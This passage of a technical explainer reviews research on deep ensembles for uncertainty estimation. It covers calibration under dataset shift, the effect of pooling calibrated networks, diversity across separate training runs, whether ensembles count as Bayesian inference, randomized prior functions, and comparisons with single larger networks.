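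- variational inference, the approximate Bayesian method that gives each weight its own bell curve
- dropout before the last layer only
- variational inference in the last layer only
- a deep ensemble of ten networks

The last-layer versions need little extra compute because only the last layer runs many times per input. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, dropout averaged 128 predictions from one trained network. Except on ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method's settings on held-out data, so most of the dropout baselines were stronger than the one in the 2017 regression test.

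The image distortions came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that add noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, or digital faults such as pixelation to ordinary test photographs. The programs produce 15 main types of distortion and four extra ones, each at five strengths. The label stays the same, since a foggy picture of a dog still shows a dog. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 of the types at all five strengths, which gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They trained the networks only on undistorted images.

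### Calibration on distorted photographs

The table gives the expected calibration error across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A quarter of the versions had an error below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
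|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
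| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest in the upper quartiles, where its error on ImageNet was about half that of dropout, the next best method. In the lower quartiles, dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble. The ensemble had the highest accuracy under shift, and the best Brier score at all three quartiles on both datasets.

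Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but not for strong ones. On CIFAR-10 its calibration error was 0.022 at the lower quartile and 0.180 at the upper, which is still better than leaving the network uncorrected. It applies the same correction whether the image is clear or barely recognisable, so it cannot respond to an unfamiliar input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more extreme case with satellite images under simulated cloud. With a temperature fitted on clear images, the calibration error was 0.403, almost the same as the 0.400 without it. Ensembles reduced the error, but it remained large.

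On MNIST, the shift consisted of rotating the digits or moving them sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under strong shift, because it was less often confident and wrong. This ranking did not hold on the other datasets, and Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet. So MNIST results, including those from 2017, are a poor guide to which method will do best on other datasets.

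An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in the single network and the dropout network on CIFAR-10. Under medium to strong shift, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the original ones. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, so the wider networks were still much smaller than the ensemble. Other researchers later matched ensembles with one larger network. Ovadia and colleagues also tried ensembles of up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the improvement.

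In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues repeated part of the test with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. At the strongest distortion, the calibration error was 0.323 for a single network, 0.251 for dropout and 0.206 for a deep ensemble. Dropout and the ensemble were almost equally accurate, at 57.8% and 57.5%. The methods ranked in the same order by calibration as in 2019, but an error of 0.206 is far too large to take the ensemble's probabilities at face value.

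An ensemble's calibration on shifted data also depends on the type of network. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), ensembles of four networks trained from scratch had calibration errors above 16% on distorted CIFAR-100 images. With pretrained networks on distorted ImageNet photographs, the ensemble's error stayed at about 1–2%, while a single network's rose from 4% to 10%.

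### Newsgroup posts and advertisements

For text classification, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, to assign posts to ten of 20 internet discussion groups. A single network was right 95.5% of the time. They then gave the networks posts from the other ten groups and text from an unrelated collection, so none of the ten possible answers was correct. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about posts from the unfamiliar groups. When the test mixed familiar and unfamiliar text, the ensemble's confident predictions were also the most accurate. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts, and the two last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than an ordinary network.

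The advertising task, which had 37 million examples, was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomizing the values of categorical features with a probability that they varied. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook it once the probability exceeded 60%. The ensemble's calibration error was only average, with a median of 0.100, compared with 0.085 for dropout and 0.097 for a single network. Temperature scaling gave a slightly worse Brier score than no correction.

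In another test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA also received sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, if every prediction for an unfamiliar class counts as wrong.

### Calibrating the members or the pool

The single networks in these image tests were overconfident, so combining their predictions improved calibration by lowering confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020; formally published in 2021), Rahaman and Thiery showed that combining the predictions of calibrated networks can make the result underconfident.

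Suppose two networks estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat. One has learned to detect whiskers and the other pointed ears. Each clue appears in half of the photographs, independently of the other. Cats appear in 90% of the photographs with both clues, 50% of those with one, and 10% of those with neither. The whiskers network should then output 0.7 when it detects whiskers, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.3 when it doesn't. The ears network does the same with ears. Both are calibrated. When both clues are present, both networks output 0.7, so their average is also 0.7, although 90% of these photographs show a cat. Two separate clues justify more confidence than either one, but an average can't exceed the highest output.

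Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect for yes/no questions. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", their score is

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the error to expect if $p$ is right. The score is zero for a calibrated forecaster, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average of $M$ members,

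$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{DC}(p_m) \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{variance of the members' probabilities}\bigr]$$

In the cat example each network scores 0 and the pool scores −0.04. The more the members differ, the more confidence the pool loses.

An experiment on the full CIFAR-100 dataset shows both sides of this:

| Prediction | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log loss |
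|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Pool | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Pool of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Pool, then temperature-scaled | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Pooling the overconfident networks reduced the calibration error from 9.8% to 5.9%, but pooling the calibrated ones raised it from 2.1% to 13.2%. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend pooling first and then fitting one temperature to the result. The calibrated single networks had a lower calibration error than any of the pools, so the ensemble lost its advantage on that measure but kept it in accuracy and log loss.

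This also helps to explain why ensembles did so well under strong shift. Rahaman and Thiery found that overconfidence grew with an image's distance from the training set. A network that is calibrated on familiar images can therefore be overconfident on unfamiliar ones, and pooling several networks helps by lowering confidence. Mild distortions cause less overconfidence, which may be why dropout did slightly better on them.

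One temperature cannot make a pool more confident on familiar inputs and less confident on strange ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead. If $f_m(x)$ are member $m$'s raw scores and $\bar f(x)$ is their average over the members, the adjusted scores are

$$\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\bigl(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)}{c_1}$$

The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between members. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 3 in one member's raw scores and by 1 in another's. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the leads become 4 and 0. If both leads had been 2, they would stay at 2. A large $c_2$ therefore lowers confidence mainly where the members disagree, while a $c_1$ below 1 raises it everywhere. The method uses the values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ that give the lowest log loss on held-out data, then applies the softmax to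 each member's adjusted scores and averages the results.

Heiss and colleagues tested this on 12 text-classification datasets, choosing members from a collection of fine-tuned language models. On most of the datasets, five members with two constants did better than 50 members with a single temperature. The held-out and test examples came from the same datasets, so these results do not show how well the constants work after a shift.

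### El Niño forecasts in a changed climate

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, used deep ensembles to forecast El Niño and La Niña, the recurring warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. Their data came from climate simulations of 1850 to 2100, with a high-emissions scenario for the future. Each network received three months of ocean temperatures, stored ocean heat and winds. It then gave probabilities for four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, in each of the next 24 months.

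They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, one on simulated data up to 1949, one up to 2024 and one up to 2098, then tested all three on separate simulations of the whole period. To remove the overall warming trend, they subtracted the average of 100 simulations from the inputs. The remaining shift was mainly in variability, such as larger swings in the heat stored in the western tropical Pacific.

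Forecasts began to get worse in the first half of the 21st century. Disagreement, measured here as the variance of the members' probabilities, rose from about 2040. It rose most in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. The members' average entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell for those more than about ten months ahead. At that longer range the networks became slightly more confident while their forecasts got worse, so a user who looked only at average entropy would have missed the problem.

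The variance also equals the amount by which pooling improves the Brier score over the average member, so the benefit of the ensemble grew with the shift. But the variance predicted the size of the errors poorly. Forecasts that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated most, although the variance rose by similar amounts for all starting phases. McAfee and Barnes also found the problem that Rahaman and Thiery had described. Because the individual members were well calibrated on the familiar climate, the pool was underconfident for forecasts a few months ahead. Temperature scaling of the pool corrected this.

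In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as comparable to the best methods for both calibration and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, citing the tests by Ovadia and colleagues as part of the evidence. No other method they compare has the top rating for both, though some that need only one network match ensembles at detection. They also warn that much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from using $M$ times the training compute, and recommend comparing methods at equal compute where possible.

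## Why independently trained networks disagree, and the comparison with Bayesian sampling

In the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, deep ensembles performed better under strong dataset shift than dropout or variational inference, although all three methods average many sets of predictions. Fort and colleagues suspected that dropout and variational inference, both Bayesian approximations, average slightly different versions of one solution, whereas separate training runs find several different solutions.

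### The loss landscape

We can picture each possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a map, with the training loss as the height of the ground. The map has one dimension for each weight. Training starts at a random point and steps downhill until it settles near a minimum, where no small step lowers the loss further. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

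A neural network's loss function has many minima, so training from different random starts can lead to different ones. Some of these differ only trivially. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same, so an ensemble of such copies would be no better than a single network. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well as weights.

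The loss rises along the straight line between two solutions, but earlier researchers had found curved paths between solutions where the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed such a path on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed considerably. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and still compute different functions.

### Distance in weights and distance in predictions

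The experiments used three network architectures: a small convolutional network with 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a medium one with 70%, and a 20-layer residual network with 90%. Fort and colleagues measured the similarity of two networks' weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compared predictions by the share of images that the two networks labelled differently.

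Copies saved at different times during one training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from separate random starts had weights almost at right angles and disagreed on many more images, although their accuracy was about the same. The initial weights and the order of the data, both set by the random seed, contributed to these differences, but the initial weights mattered more.

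Fort and colleagues then imitated cheaper Bayesian methods by sampling new networks around one trained network in four ways:

- moving all the weights some distance in a random direction
- applying dropout at a random rate
- drawing each weight from its own bell curve, fitted to the values it took late in training
- drawing all the weights together from a bell curve along the few main directions in which they moved late in training

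The samples' weights could be far from the original network's, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. None of the four methods reached the predictions of a network trained from another random start.

### The diversity-accuracy plot

Counting differing labels can mislead, because inaccurate networks disagree with others more often. A network that guesses at random would disagree with any other on most images but would be useless in an ensemble. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted diversity against accuracy. They measured a network's diversity as the share of images on which its label differs from a reference network's, divided by its own error rate, $1-a$, where $a$ is its accuracy.

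Two curves show what to expect in the extreme cases. Let $a^*$ be the reference network's accuracy and $C$ the number of classes. If the two networks make their errors independently, the share of differing labels is

$$d_{\text{independent}} = (1-a^*)\,a + a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the third covers images that both get wrong with different labels. With ten classes, two independent networks disagree on 57.6% of images if both have 64% accuracy, and on 18.9% if both have 90%. Dividing by the error rates gives 1.60 and 1.89, so the score removes most of the difference that comes from accuracy alone.

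The other curve describes a network that merely copies the reference and changes some of its labels at random:

$$d_{\text{perturbed}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^* - 1}$$

An altered copy of this kind can gain diversity only by losing accuracy. If the reference is 64% accurate and the copy is 60% accurate, the copy has changed 6.7% of the labels. An independent network with 60% accuracy would differ from the reference on 60% of them.

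For all three networks, separate starts gave a much better combination of diversity and accuracy than any of the four sampling methods. The same happened on CIFAR-100. But even separately trained networks did not reach the curve for independent errors, so they still shared some mistakes.

Averaging samples around one solution still helps. With the small network, Fort and colleagues found that it improved accuracy and the Brier score. They also found that training from separate starts improved both more, and that the gains added up when the two methods were combined. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports results for both methods in networks that are pretrained on many datasets and then make predictions for a new table of data. Deep ensembles improved the log probability of the true answers over their average member by 1.7–3.1% within the range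 covered by pretraining and by 1.8–2.7% beyond it. Sampling from a bell curve around one solution improved it over the centre of that curve by 0.2–2.5% within the range, but gave no improvement beyond it, however many samples were used.

These results are a reason to be cautious about ensembles whose members branch late from one training run or are small adapters added to the same language model, because the members may all stay near one solution.

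### The case for calling it Bayesian

Written as a formula, the Bayesian average over weight settings $w$, given the data $D$, is

$$p(y\,|\,x, D) = \int p(y\,|\,x, w)\,p(w\,|\,D)\,dw$$

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that a deep ensemble approximates this integral, with each member representing one region of the posterior. In their view the aim is to predict accurately, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. A second network that gives the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to the average, even if its weights are just as probable.

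Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable basins. For some question, networks in the first give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and those in the second 0.3, so the Bayesian prediction is 0.6. Averaging one network from each basin gives this prediction, but averaging fifty samples from the first basin gives 0.9, however accurately they describe that basin.

Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a curve-fitting problem small enough that they could compute a nearly exact answer with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between groups of data points. Adding networks to the ensemble brought it closer still, while drawing more samples barely improved variational inference.

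They also proposed MultiSWAG, a method that covers both kinds of variation. It fits a bell curve to the weights around each separately trained solution and draws 20 networks from each curve. It takes no longer to train than a plain ensemble, but it takes longer to make predictions. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had lower log loss than a plain ensemble with few training runs, and under heavy blur it was clearly better even with many.

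In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) list the assumptions under which a regression ensemble is approximate Bayesian inference. Each weight has a bell-curve prior centred on zero, which corresponds to the common practice of penalising large weights during training. The ensemble then approximates the posterior with $M$ equally probable points, one at each member's trained weights. They call this approximation crude because the real posterior has some width around each point, and leaving that width out makes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty too small. To correct this, they keep the trained members and add a calculated width to the distribution over each member's last-layer weights.

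### The case against

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished ensembles, which combine models, from Bayesian averaging, which gradually selects the best one as data accumulate. Wilson and Izmailov reply that this distinction holds for some ensembles but not for deep ones. The members of a deep ensemble all have the same design and train on all the data, so they should converge on one solution as the data grow, as the posterior does.

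This reply depends on where training ends. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove that the probability of an ensemble member ending in a given minimum equals the probability that its random start falls in that minimum's basin. The minimum's depth doesn't affect this probability, whereas the posterior gives more weight to deeper minima.

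If the two basins above still have equal width and equal prior probability, but the total training loss is 2 lower in the first, the posterior odds are $e^2$ to 1 for the first basin, or 88% to 12%, and the Bayesian prediction is 0.83. The ensemble's prediction remains 0.6 if random starts fall into the two basins equally often. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the difference in loss would be 20 and the Bayesian prediction would be almost exactly 0.9. The ensemble would still give 0.6 unless the second minimum disappeared or its predictions changed.

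Even a small difference in average loss can make Bayesian averaging strongly favour one solution over another. Over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.001 per image adds up to 50, which favours one solution by a factor of $e^{50}$ unless the prior or the widths of the basins compensate. Weighting the members equally is therefore a real departure from Bayesian averaging, even when they all look equally good.

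### One formula for ensembles and variational inference

The theorem comes from a framework that covers both methods. Instead of looking for one good weight setting $\theta$ with a low loss $\ell(\theta)$, Wild and colleagues look for a probability distribution $Q$ over weight settings that minimises

$$L(Q) = \int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{D}(Q, P)$$

The first term is the average loss of networks drawn from $Q$. The second penalizes $Q$ for differing from a fixed distribution $P$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is log loss, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\lambda$ is 1 and $P$ is the prior, then the best $Q$ is the Bayesian posterior.

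Standard variational inference minimises the same quantity but allows only simple distributions, such as one bell curve per weight, so it can't represent several separate solutions. A deep ensemble corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, which removes the penalty. Each member descends the loss from its own random start, and together the members can represent a distribution of any shape. But nothing in the training moves that distribution towards the posterior, and Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

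Restoring the penalty gives two corrected ensembles. In the first, each training step includes a pull towards the prior and some random noise. The noise lets members leave shallow minima and, given unlimited time, makes them samples from the best $Q$. The second adds another penalty that makes members repel one another. Wild and colleagues prove that its members also reach the right distribution as the number of members and the training time grow without limit.

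In practice the corrections made no consistent difference. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest log loss on three, the version with jolts on three and the one with repulsion on two. Wild and colleagues explain this with an artificial example in which only 20 members are spread over a landscape with 2,000 minima. Under every method, 16 of the members were alone in their minimum, and none of the corrections moved them far. With so few members among so many minima, each stays in the basin where it started, so the proportions that the theory corrects hardly matter.

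### Comparing ensembles with the actual posterior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used enormous computing power to compare ensembles directly with samples from the posterior. It drew the samples by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer network and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where lower ground has higher posterior probability. It pushes the particle in a random direction, simulates its slide in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the place where it ends up. The acceptance rule corrects for simulation errors, so in the long run HMC visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

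Every small step requires a pass through the whole training set, and each sample took 70,248 steps. Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains of samples. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain, which still depended on the starting point, and kept the next 240. In total, this took more than 60 million passes through the data on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The ensemble of 50 networks they used for comparison needed 25,000 passes.

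They compared each method with HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of images for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, which shows how close a near-perfect method could come. The last two rows show samplers that need less computation because they use small batches of data and skip the acceptance test. The distorted images are the ones used in the 2019 comparison.

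| Method | Clean: accuracy (%) | Clean: agreement (%) | Clean: total variation | Distorted: accuracy (%) | Distorted: agreement (%) | Distorted: total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
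| Langevin sampler | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| Cyclical HMC with batches | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 0.194 |

The ensemble came much closer to HMC than a single network, and closer than variational inference, which people usually regard as the more Bayesian method. This supports Wilson and Izmailov. But on clean images the ensemble was no closer than the samplers that need less computation than HMC. Izmailov and colleagues write that it was closer than the Langevin sampler in total variation, but their table gives 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for the sampler. The ensemble's predictions were also more confident than those of HMC. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) later used the same kind of reference and found that ensembles whose members also use dropout or similar methods matched the posterior better than plain ones in several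 settings.

On clean images, HMC had the best log loss and accuracy. It was also slightly better than the ensemble at using low confidence to detect unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues measured this by the chance that a method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image than to a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The chance was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, and 0.881 and 0.853 with house numbers from SVHN.

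The ranking reversed on distorted images, where HMC was right 70.9% of the time, six percentage points below the ensemble and no better than a single ordinary network. Under the strongest distortions, the single network did better than HMC. An ensemble's robustness to shift therefore can't come from its closeness to the posterior, at least for this network and prior. Making the posterior more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes improved HMC's robustness considerably, which also suggests that the exact posterior was part of the problem.

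The HMC chains also suggest that good solutions don't all lie in separate basins. By a standard diagnostic, one chain varied almost as much as several chains together for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the test images, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated minima, so there must be connected regions of high posterior probability that contain many different functions. This fits with Fort and colleagues' finding that predictions changed along low-loss paths. Their four sampling methods produced little variety because they stayed near one solution, and a sampler that travels much further can produce more.

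### Sampling around each member

Long chains take too much computation for most networks, so a compromise is to start a short chain from each trained member. This can work very well on small datasets. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) compares such "Bayesian deep ensembles" with plain ones. On Ionosphere, a small classification dataset, one member with sampling had a log loss of 0.154 and an accuracy of 94.4%, while a plain ensemble of 8,000 networks had 0.292 and 91.5%, despite using nearly 1,000 times as much computation. On Airfoil, a regression dataset, ten members with sampling also clearly beat 125 plain ones that took about as long to train.

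The result does not hold in every setting. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that large enough plain ensembles generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. Uncertainty around each solution probably matters most when the dataset is small and constrains each solution only loosely.

### Giving each member its own prior

A plain ensemble's uncertainty estimate also comes only from differences in training. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a program that learns by trial and error and has not yet received any reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the program has never visited. The members then agree, so the ensemble gives the program no reason to explore those places.

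Their repair gives each member a second network with random weights that never change, called its prior function. The member's prediction is the sum of the trainable network and this fixed one, and training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the data:

1. Draw random starting weights for the trainable network $f_k$.
2. Make a noisy version of the training data for this member, by adding random noise to the targets or by taking a bootstrap sample.
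3. Draw a random prior function $p_k$ and fix it.
4. Train $f_k$ so that $f_k + p_k$ fits the noisy data.

Each trainable network learns to cancel out its prior function where data are plentiful, so the members agree there. Training doesn't require this where there are no data, so the members usually keep some of the differences between their prior functions. In the example without rewards, some members will predict a reward in unvisited places by chance. The program follows the predictions of one randomly chosen member in each attempt at the task, so it visits those places when it picks one of these members.

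For a linear model with bell-curve noise and a bell-curve prior, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact samples from the posterior when training also penalises large weights in the trainable part. Suppose the model is $y = \theta x$, with a prior for $\theta$ of mean 0 and variance 1, noise of variance 1, and a single observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5. In the procedure, a member draws $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and a noisy target $\tilde y$ with mean 2 and variance 1, then finds the correction $\theta$ that minimises

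$$\bigl(\tilde y - \tilde\theta - \theta\bigr)^2 + \theta^2$$

The best correction is $(\tilde y - \tilde\theta)/2$, so the member's final slope is $(\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/2$. Across members, the slopes have mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, matching the exact Bayesian posterior. In a plain ensemble trained on the single observation, every member would have a slope of 2, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

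In the linear case, pulling each member's weights towards its own random draw, as Pearce and colleagues later did with neural networks, gives the same samples as adding a separate prior function to each member. With neural networks the two methods differ, and neither gives exact posterior samples. Osband and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, separate prior functions worked significantly better than pulling on the weights, and also better than ensembles without any prior. They suggest that a network's millions of weights are a poor way to express prior beliefs about a few outputs. With a separate prior function, the initial weights also need only be a good starting point for training.

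## Whether one larger network does the same job

Fort and colleagues attributed the strength of deep ensembles to the variety of solutions that separate training runs find. A single network lacks this variety, but enlarging it often makes it predict as well as an ensemble of smaller networks. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether there is any reason to prefer the ensemble when both perform equally well. They tested two supposed advantages of ensembles, better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data and greater robustness to distribution shift, and concluded that a larger network could provide both.

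### Disagreement at equal average uncertainty

The argument for ensembles is that training makes the members agree on familiar inputs, but they can still differ on unfamiliar ones. Pooling their predictions then lowers confidence where they differ. If this is right, disagreement between members is a warning sign that no single network can provide.

To test this, Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a distribution $p$ over the classes as

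$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. The uncertainty of the pooled prediction is the members' average uncertainty plus their variance, summed over the classes:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \text{Var}$$

If four members give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, the total uncertainty is 0.5, made up of 0.095 average member uncertainty and 0.405 variance. If all four give 0.5, the total is still 0.5 but the variance is zero.

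Individual members are less certain about unfamiliar images, and uncertain members tend to disagree more, even on familiar images. Higher disagreement on unfamiliar images would therefore not be enough to confirm the hypothesis that disagreement is a separate warning sign. To test it, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the average member was equally uncertain. If the hypothesis is right, members should still disagree more on the unfamiliar ones.

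They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each had five members that differed only in their seeds. The unfamiliar images came from three kinds of source:

- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new test sets that other researchers collected by following the original procedures
- CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet
- the synthetic distortions by Hendrycks and Dietterich

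Variance was higher on unfamiliar images overall, as earlier researchers had found. But at equal average uncertainty, the curves for familiar and unfamiliar images were nearly identical. In the main examples, the areas under them differed by about 1%. Most of the other differences were very small too, and many were not statistically significant. The few exceptions, such as a 169-layer network under the strongest noise, followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets. Using mutual information instead of variance led to the same conclusion.

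The members therefore disagreed more on the unfamiliar sets because those sets contained more images that the individual members were already uncertain about. A single network's uncertainty carries much of the same information, although averaging over five networks makes it less noisy.

A Gaussian process behaved differently when Abe and colleagues fitted it to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0. Its epistemic variance was much higher outside the data than inside it, even when comparing points with the same noise level. They take this as evidence that an ensemble's members are not true samples from a Bayesian posterior, and they advise caution in using the members' disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

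All the unfamiliar images in this test belonged to classes the networks had learned. The test therefore does not show whether disagreement adds information when the right answer is not among those classes, as when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to digit classifiers.

### Why the gain in Brier score equals the variance

The variance also measures how much pooling improves the Brier score. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and let $p_{m,i}$ be member $m$'s probability for class $i$. The member's error is the sum of its distance from the pool and the pool's own error:

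$$p_{m,i} - y_i = (p_{m,i} - \bar p_i) + (\bar p_i - y_i)$$

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, $2(p_{m,i} - \bar p_i)(\bar p_i - y_i)$. It disappears on averaging over the members, because their distances from their own average sum to zero. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,i}-y_i)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,i}-\bar p_i)^2 + (\bar p_i-y_i)^2$$

Summing over the classes gives the result, with the Brier score here also a sum over classes instead of an average:

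$$\text{average member Brier score} - \text{pooled Brier score} = \text{Var}$$

Abe and colleagues reverse the two scores in their main text, which would make the gain negative, but the derivation in their appendix ends with them in the correct order.

Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true answer to a yes/no question. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50. The pool averages their probabilities to 0.6 and scores 0.32. The gain of 0.18 equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the two answers (0.09 each). If the other answer were true, the members would average 0.90 and the pool would score 0.72, so the gain would still be 0.18. But for log loss, the gain from averaging probabilities depends on which answer is true.

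### Four small networks and one wide network

To test whether the gain from ensembling comes from variance, one can check whether a larger network improves on the same images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, residual networks with 18 layers, with one WideResNet-18-4, which is four times as wide. The ensemble classified 94.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the wide network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, they scored 86.10% and 86.26%. Their Brier scores were also about equal, at 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

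Abe and colleagues then calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18's Brier score for each image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because an image on which the single ResNet-18 did badly leaves room for both to improve. To allow for this, they also compared two ensembles with each other and two single networks with each other. The ensemble and the wide network were about as similar as these pairs. The same was true of the wide network and an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design.

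"Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?" concludes that disagreement among an ensemble's networks on an image estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction. That is still useful to know, but it is different from how much more data would help.

Making every layer four times as wide multiplies the number of weights in most layers by about 16, so the wide network had roughly four times as many weights as the whole ensemble. The experiment shows that a single network can match the ensemble's performance, but not that it can do so with the same resources.

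### Accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift

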